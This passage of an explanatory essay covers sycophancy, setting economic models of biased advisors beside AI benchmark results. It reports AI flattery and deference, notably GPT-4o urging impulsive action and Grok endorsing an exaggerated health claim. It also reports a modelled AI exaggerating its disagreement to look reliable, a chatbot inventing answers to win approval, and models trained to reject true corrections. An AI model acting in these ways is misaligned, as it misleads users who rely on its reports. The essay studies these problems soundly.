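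This benchmark's implied posterior takes account of E but gives the user's opinion no weight, so a model that sensibly learned something from that opinion would be marked wrong. The third-party comparison avoids that problem, but Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it. If so, the comparison subtracts some sycophancy along with the learning.

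The comparison also doesn't measure how far a model moves for opinions in general. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers, its extra shift toward the user, beyond its shift toward a third party, fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But its shift toward the third party rose from about zero to 0.657. The model had mostly stopped distinguishing between the two, and an unsupported opinion from the user still moved it two thirds as far as before.

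The numbers also depend on how the questions are asked. When the researchers asked each question five times and allowed the answers to vary, the smallest Llama's original score was 0.350 instead of 1.163. The models' probabilities were inconsistent even before anyone offered an opinion, with typical errors against their own implied posteriors ranging from 20 to 45 percentage points.

### The Pander Score: measuring ordinary replies

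People seldom ask an assistant for a bare probability, so Botas and colleagues score ordinary prose. Their two judge models estimate what the author of each prompt or reply would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. A price of 80 cents means 80% confidence. If the two judges differ by more than 20 points, the researchers discard the item, and otherwise they take the average. For each claim they then fit a line,

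log[c / (1 − c)] = a + b × log[v / (1 − v)]

where v is the confidence in the user's prompt and c the confidence in the model's reply. The intercept a allows for the fact that some claims are better supported than others. The slope b, averaged over all the claims and multiplied by 100, is the Pander Score.

GLM-5.2's conversational score of 28 means that if one user sounds 20% confident and another 80%, replies centred on 50% would sound about 40% and 60% confident. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, xAI's Grok 4.6 14 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7. When users assigned tasks instead, GLM-5.2's score rose to 70, which would put the same two replies at about 27% and 73%, and Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19.

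The researchers counted only tasks where it mattered whether the claim was true, so preparing one side of a debate would not qualify. In one task, a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 wrote the sign with the exaggerated number and endorsed it. Claude Fable 5 also wrote a usable sign, but corrected the number.

The Pander Score compares replies with a flat line, on which the user's opinion makes no difference, rather than with a Bayesian posterior. That standard is reasonable for the claims in the test, which cover subjects such as nutrition and history, where a user is unlikely to have information the model lacks. It would be wrong for the founder, who has information about her own product that no model has.

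The method therefore depends on keeping evidence out of the prompts, and Botas and colleagues could test this part least well. Their two screening models flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts as containing new evidence. Of 77 prompts that human raters also assessed, the screen flagged one and the raters flagged five others. The raters found the task confusing, so the disagreement does not show that the screen fails, but it gives little reason to trust the screen.

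The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's prompts than on the other's, but the ranking hardly changed. The test covers only single messages in English, so it doesn't measure how models respond when a user keeps pressing them.

### Models that learn too little

A model can avoid deferring to users by ignoring everyone's suggestions. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when either a user or a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, suggested another option. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet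 5.

In another experiment, they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models followed a user's false claim about as often as when the user would see the answer. This suggests that much of what looks like flattery is careless learning, in which a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts. Either way, the founder has the same problem, because the answer contains her own opinion and she may count it twice.

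*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how four small open models responded to pressure and to evidence. After a model had answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" After it had answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a reference note with relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after receiving the note. When the same note was presented as the user's opinion, Llama corrected only 53.9%, and the other three models also corrected fewer answers when the note came from the user. So these models could give in to a user who offered no evidence and still give too little weight to evidence a user did offer.

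Training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset cut its yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut its corrections by about 50 points. On a set of questions about obscure people and works, though, the same kind of training reduced yielding and increased corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained the model on both skills together, it improved at both on three of four datasets.

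### Asking with opposite leanings

The founder can test an assistant on her own question simply by asking it twice with opposite leanings, as described earlier. She should use separate conversations with memory of past chats turned off, give the same facts each time, and add a third conversation in which she gives no view. Asking for probabilities is better than asking only for verdicts, because an assistant may shift from 55% to 80% without changing its verdict.

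If the assistant sides with her both times, it may be following her, or its answers may vary by chance. An assistant that tossed a coin would side with her in both conversations one time in four. To tell which is happening, she can repeat the neutral question a few times and see how much the answer changes.

Passing the test once proves little. Suppose the assistant has the same evidence each time and pleases her with probability α. It will always support the leaning its evidence favours, but will support the opposite one only when it is pleasing her, so each pair of questions exposes it with probability α. An assistant that pleases her half the time passes one pair in two, but passes pairs on three different questions only one time in eight. The strength of the leaning matters too. *AI Pandering*, which examined political conversations between chatbots and simulated users, found the most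 pandering toward users with extreme views, so an assistant that resists a mild hint may still yield to a firm conviction. Given the Pander Score results, she should also try phrasing the question as a task, for instance by asking for a launch plan.

The neutral version is harder to write than it looks, because "Will my product cover its costs?" already suggests what she hopes to hear. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) tests models with a bet between the user and another person, so that siding with the user harms the other person. The founder could describe a bet between two people without saying which one she is.

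The test detects only whether the assistant's answer depends on her view. An assistant that predicts failure for every product passes, as does one that makes the same honest mistake three times. To check for rigidity, she can add real evidence, such as a large advance order, and see whether the probability changes. A changed answer does not always show deference. If she says that she is confident because forty customers have paid deposits, the assistant should move toward her view. The two leanings therefore have to be opinions stated without evidence, though even these may deserve some weight on a subject she knows well.

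She cannot run the test in this form on a human advisor, because he will remember the first conversation. But she can ask for his verdict before she reveals her own view, then tell him what she knows and ask again. If he says 33% and then 60%, she has both figures she needs to avoid counting her evidence twice.

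## Cheap talk: when costless advice can still inform

The calculations so far treated the advisor's reporting policy as fixed. But an advisor usually wants something when he speaks, and a listener who knows what he wants will interpret his words accordingly. Economists study this problem in models of cheap talk. A message is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified, as is usually true of "I agree".

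Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that messages can inform even when they don't directly affect anyone's payoff, because the listener acts on them and those actions can matter to both sides. In their example, a company, Rayco, is hiring Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two equally likely. It has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that an able person would find boring and do badly. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she will tell the truth, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and Rayco will learn nothing.

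### Babbling

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own part. Even when Sally and Rayco want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which she tells it nothing. If Rayco ignores whatever she says, she gains nothing by telling the truth and may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. This is a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in lecture notes also called *Cheap Talk*, notes that every cheap-talk game has one.

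Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in a case like this. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If Sally has no reason to lie, Rayco will believe her.

Babbling is harder to avoid when an advisor wants the same response whatever the state. Suppose he always wants the founder to launch her product. If a certain message would persuade her to launch, he would send it whether the product was good or bad. The message would therefore be no evidence that the product was good, and a founder who understood this would not be persuaded.

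An advisor who cares only about the founder's approval is in the same position if the founder gives it before finding out whether he was right. Suppose she rates his advice at the end of each meeting and gives higher ratings when he agrees with her. He will agree whatever his research shows, so she learns nothing from his agreement. If she rated him a year later, after seeing the sales figures, his rating would depend on whether he was right, and he would have a reason to report what his research showed.

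This argument assumes that the advisor strictly prefers one response. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't mind which good she sells, so she can credibly say which is better. If the value of each good to the buyer, and the value of buying nothing, are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a founder who rated agreement and disagreement exactly the same would leave her advisor free to be honest. But Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because even a slight preference between the messages could decide which one the sender chooses. So a founder who is slightly warmer toward people who agree with her might learn nothing from an advisor with no other stake in the matter.

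### An advisor with a small bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed advisors whose interests partly match the listener's. In the standard version of their model, the state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The advisor observes it and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action a. Their losses are

listener: (a − ω)²

advisor: (a − ω − b)²

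The listener wants her action to equal the state, while the advisor wants it to exceed the state by b, his bias. Both know b.

Suppose the founder will sell somewhere between 0 and 10,000 units in her first year, with every figure equally likely, and wants to make exactly as many as she will sell. Her advisor knows that number. He also supplies the packaging, so he would like her to make 400 more, which means b = 0.04. If she took his forecasts at face value, he would say 5,400 when the true figure was 5,000. If she subtracted 400 to correct for this, he would say 5,800, so she can't trust any exact figure he gives.

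Farrell and Rabin explain why he can still tell her something. If she responds to only a few broad statements, the smallest available exaggeration may be larger than he wants. With b = 0.04, the most informative equilibrium has four statements:

| What the advisor says about sales | How many units the founder makes |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50 |
| Between 100 and 1,800 | 950 |
| Between 1,800 and 5,100 | 3,450 |
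| Above 5,100 | 7,550 |

A producer makes the average of the sales range her advisor names. If she will sell 5,000 units, he would like her to make 5,400. If he names the true range, she makes 3,450, which is 1,950 fewer than he wants. If he names the top range, she makes 7,550, which is 2,150 more than he wants, so he tells the truth.

The boundaries come from a condition of indifference. When the state is exactly at the boundary between two ranges, the advisor must be equally happy with either statement, or he would lie in some nearby state. His ideal action there must therefore lie halfway between the two actions she might take. At 5,100 he wants 5,500, which is 2,050 from both 3,450 and 7,550. In general, if ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the lengths of the ranges, the condition gives

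ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b

so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The lengths of N ranges must add up to 1, which gives

N × ℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

An equilibrium can have N ranges only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At b = 0.04, it can have at most four. At b = 0.12, it can have at most two, so the packaging supplier who wants 1,200 extra units can say only whether sales will be above or below 2,600. Two ranges require 4b to be less than 1, so babbling is the only equilibrium when b is 0.25 or more.

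There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of ranges, down to the single range of babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. The founder's typical error, measured as the square root of her average squared error, is about 2,900 units without advice, about 1,900 with the more biased supplier and 1,150 with the less biased one. The ranges are narrowest at the bottom, so a supplier who wants her to make more can be most precise when he has bad news.

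His bias hurts him too. At b = 0.04, his average loss is 0.0148, but it would be 0.0016 if he always told her the exact truth and she believed him. He would commit to honesty before learning the state if he could, but once he knows it he prefers to exaggerate.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI assistant has the same problem. Cheng and Reshidi assume that a company binds its model to a reporting policy that users know. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) prefer the cheap-talk model, because a language model answers after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Training partly fixes a model's policy, but a founder can rely on that policy only if she can find out what it is.

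### A bias that follows the listener

The packaging supplier is a poor model of a sycophant in one respect. He wants every client to produce more, so anyone reading his forecasts knows they lean high. A sycophant pushes a hopeful client's figures up and a pessimistic client's figures down, so a reader must know whether the client was hopeful or pessimistic to interpret them.

The change of direction also affects what the advisor can credibly say. Suppose the founder expects to sell 5,000 units, the midpoint of the possible range, and her advisor wants her to move only a third of the way from that figure to the truth. If she will sell 8,000, he wants her to make 6,000. Crawford and Sobel's indifference condition then allows exactly two statements, "more than you expect" and "less than you expect", after which she makes 7,500 or 2,500. He has no reason to lie, because the figure he wants is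 always on the same side of 5,000 as the truth.

This remains true as long as he wants her to move at all. Unlike a supplier with a large fixed bias, who can tell her nothing, this advisor can always tell her whether she is too hopeful or too gloomy. He differs from the advisor who cares only about her approval because he wants her decision to depend at least partly on the truth.

### When disagreement is costly

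A message can be credible despite a conflict of interest if it is harder to send when false than when true. The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to education in the 1970s. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a demanding job is worth 2 units more to Sally than an undemanding one if she is able, and 1 more if she is not, so she wants it either way. Suppose a difficult course would take her 1 unit of effort if she is able and 3 if she is not. Only an able Sally would take the course to get the job, so completing it shows her ability even if she learns nothing from it.

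A signal can be informative even if its cost is the same whether or not the claim is true, as long as the gain from being believed differs. Suppose a course cost Sally 1.5 units whether or not she was able. It would be worth taking only if she was able, because only then would she gain more than 1.5 units from being believed. Economists call this kind of fixed cost "burned money".

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost rises with the size of the lie, and might come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every advisor still exaggerates. The listener adjusts for this, so an advisor who told the truth would lead her to believe too low a figure. When the true figure is low, she can work it out exactly from the inflated report.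 Advisors with high figures run out of room to exaggerate and make the same few top claims, so she cannot tell them apart. Reports approach the truth as the cost of lying rises, while exaggeration grows extreme and more advisors make the same claims as the cost becomes small.

Disagreeing with a client can be costly in this way. Suppose it costs the founder's advisor goodwill worth $10,000 to him, whether or not he is right. He also has a stake in her business, so persuading her to drop a bad product is worth $15,000 to him, and persuading her to drop a good one costs him $15,000. If he thinks the product will fail with probability p, and she will follow his advice, he speaks up only when

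15,000p − 15,000(1 − p) > 10,000

which requires p to be above 5/6. His objection therefore tells her that he thinks failure is at least 83% likely. If objecting cost him nothing, he would speak up at anything over 50%, and she would learn less from each objection. If it cost him more than $15,000, he would never object. And without a stake in her business, he would have no reason to pay even a small price, so the cost of disagreeing would only keep him quiet.

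An advisor risks little by disagreeing with a listener who rewards disagreement. Some clients admire advisors who stand up to them, and an advisor who knows this can win their approval by objecting to something in every meeting, though the same objections may take courage with other clients.

Cheng and Reshidi show how a wish to look competent can have the same effect. In their model, a company advertises a certain level of reliability, but its AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. A reliable model has good evidence, so it gives less weight to what the user already believed and its answers tend to be bolder. The honest answers of a less reliable model stay closer to her view. To hide this, the company has the weaker model exaggerate its disagreement. (In other models of reputation, a similar wish leads advisors to conform.)

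Suppose an AI model's evidence deserves 40% of the weight in a sales estimate, and the founder's own expectation deserves the rest. If the model were as good as advertised, its evidence would deserve 90%. She expects to sell 1,000 units a month, and the model's honest estimate is 900. In Cheng and Reshidi's analysis, if she never checks its answers, the company does best by having the model exaggerate the gap by half and report 850. If she checks every answer against the true figure, the company does best with a report of about 890. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, as long as she checks all answers equally often. The 850 is still evidence that sales will be below 1,000, but she would overreact if she treated it as the estimate of a more reliable model.

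Training models not to be sycophantic may also produce disagreement that conveys no information. If a model is as likely to disagree with a user when she is right as when she is wrong, its disagreement is no evidence that she is wrong. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user suggesting the right answer and adding "I am not sure". It concludes that simply training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject true information. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about the suggestion, accepted between 65% and 80% of the corrections.

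### People reveal and believe too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, the computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number s, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number, true or false, and could also have the computer pick one at random from a set. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. They earned

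receiver: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

points, which the researchers converted into dollars. Both players knew d, the sender's bias, and no two students met more than once.

The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang observed:

| Sender's bias d | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: observed | Message and action: predicted | Message and action: observed |
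|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.542 |

As the theory predicts, when the bias was larger, messages contained less information and receivers trusted them less. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium.

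At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and receivers should always choose 5. Senders reported a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, as expected of people who wanted a high action. Yet the secret number averaged 6.0 when they reported a 9 and 2.9 when they reported a 1, so the messages were informative. But receivers trusted the high reports too much. After hearing a 9 they chose 6.6 on average, and over all rounds they earned 65.8 points. They could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

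Cai and Wang found no clear movement toward equilibrium with experience in a session of 31 rounds at d = 4. To test whether receivers were deferring to senders as experts, they gave senders a signal that was random one time in ten, but receivers still relied on the messages. Two explanations fitted the data fairly well. One is that people reason to different depths. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them, while others think one or more steps ahead. About 75% of the students fitted one of these types. The other is that players judge their opponents correctly but make mistakes in choosing their own best response.

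Kartik cites such experiments as consistent with a cost of lying, which could explain why senders revealed so much. But the receivers in Kartik's model correctly adjust for exaggeration, and many of these students did not.

### Language models as biased advisors

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the state, its bias and how both players would score, and asked for a single message. The main design used five biases from 0 to 0.12, 200 states and three sets of instructions, which were neutral, stressed the model's own payoff or stressed honesty. With further tests, the researchers collected 39,569 messages. They measured the information in the messages on a scale from 0, for babbling, to 1, for full revelation:

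| Bias b | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The observed figures leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

The models typically reported the state plus their bias rather than a range. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the founder's case, an advisor who knew she would sell 5,000 units and wanted her to make 1,200 extra would say 6,200. The models' messages revealed almost the same amount whether they were asked to be honest or to maximise their own payoff.

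A listener who knows such an advisor's policy can subtract 1,200 to get the exact figure, but one who takes him at his word makes 6,200 units, which is what he wants. In the benchmark, the listener was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages and the true states, so it learned to subtract the bias and the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

Some models could construct the equilibrium when the researchers told them how many ranges it had. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range at least 84% of the time at every bias tested, and GPT-5.5 at least 65%. The other two reasoning models, Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, did so less often, and the four models without extended reasoning never did. When the researchers then asked for an impossible number of ranges, Gemini still named a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so its earlier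 success may have come from following the hint rather than working out the equilibrium.

The models had no incentive to use the equilibrium in this game. Against a listener who subtracts the bias, a model with b = 0.12 loses 0.0144 on average by revealing the state and 0.0496 by naming only the equilibrium ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the models are honest. Their experiment did not test what the models would do if being vague reduced their losses, or if the listener believed every number she heard.

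## Why advisors drift toward the listener's view

The simplest explanation for an advisor's agreeableness is that his client likes agreement and pays for it. But an advisor can also benefit from agreeing when the client wants only the truth. In several economic models, the client pushes her advisors toward her own view just by trying to work out which of them are good.

### Paying a worker to match the manager's guess

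Suppose the founder hires an analyst to estimate her product's monthly sales. She wants to reward careful work, but she has to decide on his bonus long before there are any sales, so she can compare his estimate only with her own rough guess. If she pays him more the closer his estimate is to her guess, he has some reason to do good research, since a well-researched estimate and her guess should both be near the truth, but he also has a reason to find out what her guess is.

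In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms evaluate performance subjectively. The incentive comes from the firm's need to make people work, so it doesn't require a vain supervisor. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, the manager and the worker each have a noisy estimate of the same number, and the worker can spend his effort improving his own estimate or learning the manager's.

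Some invented figures show how badly this can distort a report. Suppose the analyst's research is typically off by 100 units and the founder's guess by 200. From her remarks in meetings, he can tell what her guess is to within about 100. His research points to sales of 600, and her remarks suggest that she has 1,000 in mind. If he has nothing else to go on, then

best estimate of sales = 5/6 × 600 + 1/6 × 1,000 = 667

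best estimate of her guess = 1/6 × 600 + 5/6 × 1,000 = 933

He should tell her 667, but he can expect the largest bonus if he says 933.

A founder who understood this could try to work back from his report to his research. But she doesn't know exactly how he read her remarks, so her estimate would typically miss actual sales by about 510 units, compared with 100 for the research itself. He would have reported 600 if she had kept her guess entirely to herself. If she had told him her guess outright, he would have repeated it and she would have learned nothing.

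A manager in this position should therefore hide her opinion until the report is in. Overcoming Bias objects that managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation the post offers is that these managers have bosses too. An investor who can't judge a founder's forecasts may judge her by whether her staff agree with her, which gives her a reason to tell them her opinion.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive contracts because, although they encourage effort, they weaken workers' reasons to be honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that with the right contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker will both exert effort and report truthfully.

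### Why a conforming source looks better

The founder's analyst conforms to her views because of how she pays him. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) found a similar pressure to conform among newspapers and broadcasters that only want their audiences to think them accurate.

Suppose the founder, who is 70% confident that her product will cover its costs, orders a report from a market research firm she has never used. She thinks the firm is equally likely to be perfect or to be an ordinary one that is right 80% of the time. A perfect firm will confirm her view with probability 0.70, because that is how likely she thinks it is to be true. An honest ordinary firm will confirm it with probability 0.62, since its mistakes contradict her more often than they support her. By Bayes' rule:

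P(perfect | the firm agrees) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%

P(perfect | the firm disagrees) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%

The founder is reasoning correctly. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, a newspaper announces cold fusion, and a reader who thinks this very unlikely should conclude that the paper probably has poor information or poor judgement. But the founder's reasoning gives an ordinary firm that hopes for more of her business a reason to hide findings she doesn't expect.

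It can't bury all of them. If ordinary firms always agreed with her, only a perfect firm would ever disagree, and disagreement would be the best possible sign of quality. When she never learns the truth, the firm's reports must in equilibrium agree with her exactly as often as a perfect firm's would. In the most informative equilibrium of this kind, the share of contrary findings that an ordinary firm suppresses is

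(2θ − 1)(1 − q) / [θ(1 − q) + (1 − θ)q]

where θ is her prior, which must lie between 50% and q, and q is the firm's accuracy. For the founder this is 0.08 / 0.38, or 21%. The firm then agrees with her 70% of the time, and she goes on thinking it 50% likely to be perfect whatever it reports. An ordinary firm that does this is equivalent to an advisor with a pleasing rate of 0.21, and the likelihood ratio of its agreement falls from 4 to 2.3. The pull grows with her confidence. At a prior of 60% the firm suppresses 9% of contrary findings, and at 75% it suppresses 29%.

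Later checking weakens the pull, because a firm that sided with her and turned out to be wrong has shown that it isn't perfect. After a contrary finding, an ordinary firm that started with the same 70% prior thinks the product has only a 37% chance of covering its costs. If it agrees with her anyway and she finds out what happened, it has a 63% chance of ruining its reputation. Suppose the firm simply wants her to think it as likely as possible to be perfect. Gentzkow and Shapiro's conditions then give:

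| Chance that she later learns the truth | Contrary findings that an ordinary firm suppresses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 38% or more | None |

A listener doesn't have to check every report to get honest ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, where readers soon see the result, and more in reports on a foreign war or the effects of a tax policy. In their model, a firm that distorts its findings also risks a rival publishing the truth, but that risk may disappear if both firms have the same owner.

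The pull toward the founder's view can leave both the founder and the firm worse off. The founder would pay more for honest reports, so if perfect firms were rare, an ordinary firm could gain from a rule that forced it to be honest. Without such a rule, once the firm has its findings, it does better to slant them toward the founder's view.

### When agreement looks suspicious

If advisors gain by conforming, the founder might decide to reward those who disagree with her. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows how this can go wrong. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also oppose affirmative action, so if she gives her honest view, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on everything else. She therefore recommends a policy she believes is mistaken.

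In Morris's model, a good advisor wants exactly what the decision maker wants, and a biased one always pushes for the same action. The founder faces a similar problem if half the advisors she might hire are flatterers who back every product. Suppose half of all products are good, and an honest advisor truthfully reports evidence that is right 80% of the time. If her advisor backs a product that then succeeds, her estimate of the probability that he is honest still falls from 50% to 44%, because honest advisors back only 80% of good products while flatterers back them all. If the product fails, her estimate falls to 17%. If he advises against the product, she becomes certain that he is honest, even if he was wrong.

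The advisor cares about the listener's trust because it determines how much good he can do later. At the last decision, when he no longer has to protect his reputation, his backing raises her belief that a product is good from 50% to 60% if she thinks he is 50% likely to be honest, and to 75% if she thinks he is 90% likely to be. He may therefore speak against a good product now so that she will listen to him about a more important one next year.

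If the later decisions matter enough to the advisor, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which his advice tells the founder nothing about the product. As honest advisors avoid backing products, backing one becomes more damaging to an advisor's reputation, so biased advisors stop as well. Opposing a product then no longer shows that an advisor is honest.

Morris allows that the listener may gain more from tracking advisors' reputations than she loses in honest advice, because watching for bias makes biased advisors more careful and helps her identify them. But she can't treat dissent as proof of integrity. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe another reason dissent may be empty. A person who alone knows how good his information is may defy an instruction so that others will think he is capable.

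The founder might instead look for an advisor who shares her outlook and so has no reason to hide anything. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, analyse this choice with advisors who must work to find evidence and can withhold it but not falsify it. An advisor who thinks the founder is mistaken has two reasons to work harder than a like-minded one. He expects the evidence to persuade her, and he knows that if he reports nothing, she will suspect him of hiding something that supports her view. The drawback is that he sometimes does hide such evidence. Che and Kartik show that her best choice is an advisor who disagrees with her at least a little, because a small difference of opinion gives him a worthwhile reason to investigate but leads him to withhold almost nothing. The advantage of disagreement disappears if she lets him make the decision, since he then has nobody to persuade.

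### Training on human approval

AI companies reward approval more directly. OpenAI describes fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies then typically show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to build a scoring system, usually a second model that predicts what people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so its replies score higher.

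This process can magnify even a slight preference for agreement among raters. In a textbook version of the method, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to a power k that measures how hard the company pushes for high scores. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to agree or disagree with a user, and raters choose the agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. After training, the odds that the assistant agrees are (3/2)ᵏ, so it agrees 60% of the time with k = 1, 88% with k = 5, and 98% with k = 10.

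This can happen even if raters don't enjoy agreement. A rater who doesn't know the right answer, like the founder with an unfamiliar research firm, may reasonably think the reply that fits her expectations is better informed. Users' reactions have the same effect, since people tend to prefer and trust assistants that agree with them.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it on April 28 because it was too agreeable. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

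OpenAI's follow-up, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, identifies a change in training that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot's new memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and released the update because its other results were good.

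Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, long before they find out whether the advice was good. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that the pull toward the listener's view is strongest in this situation, when the advice has not been checked against the outcome. OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if users come to see how the advice turned out, but not if they stay satisfied without finding out.

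### Two chatbots competing for a user's approval

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) ask whether training on comparisons has to produce this result. In their model, a user compares two chatbots' answers to the same question. One chatbot is grounded, meaning it has the documents or tools to find the answer. The other lacks these and makes its answer up. The user has a rough idea of the answer, which neither chatbot can see. She tries to pick the grounded chatbot, and each chatbot answers in the way that makes her most likely to pick it.

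Suppose the founder asks about first-year sales, which are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000 units, and her hunch is always within 2,000 units of the truth. She can reject any answer more than 2,000 units from her hunch. An invented answer between 4,000 and 6,000 passes this test 40% of the time, but an invented answer of 10,000 passes only 20%. If she tosses a coin whenever both answers pass, the ungrounded chatbot does best by choosing an answer in the middle of the range. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy, because it favours answers she is already inclined to accept.

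She can remove the ungrounded chatbot's incentive to stay in the middle by favouring the more extreme answer when both pass. To do this, she must choose that chatbot 87% of the time when it answers 10,000 and passes, and 43% of the time when it answers 5,000 and passes, so that either answer wins about 17% of the time overall. In the resulting equilibrium, the ungrounded chatbot's invented answers have the same distribution as the true answers, and the grounded chatbot gives the true answer. Favouring extreme answers doesn't reduce her chance of choosing the right one, because when two answers pass, they are equally likely to be right.

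She still picks the wrong chatbot 17% of the time, but Hörner and Onuchic prove that neither a different rule nor a longer debate between the chatbots would lower this figure. The result depends on how she breaks ties. If a company instead rewarded each chatbot according to how likely she thought it was to be grounded, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, and the ungrounded chatbot would return to the middle.

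A good reputation also encourages caution. Suppose the founder initially thought one chatbot was 60% likely to be the grounded one. If that chatbot were in fact ungrounded, it would invent only answers between about 1,700 and 8,300. Its less trusted rival would still use the whole range.

The founder's hunch is useful only if she keeps it from the chatbots. If she put it in her prompt, the ungrounded chatbot could always give a figure within 2,000 units of it, and she would have no better than an even chance of picking the grounded one. A user who opens with her own estimate therefore loses her best way to tell the two apart, much like a manager who reveals her guess before the analyst reports.

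### When users check what surprises them

Cheng and Reshidi describe one way sycophancy can arise even when nobody rewards agreement. In the earlier example of their model, the founder expected sales of 1,000 and the AI's honest estimate was 900. The company had the AI exaggerate the gap so that it would seem as reliable as advertised. Exaggeration is the company's best policy as long as the founder checks all answers equally often.

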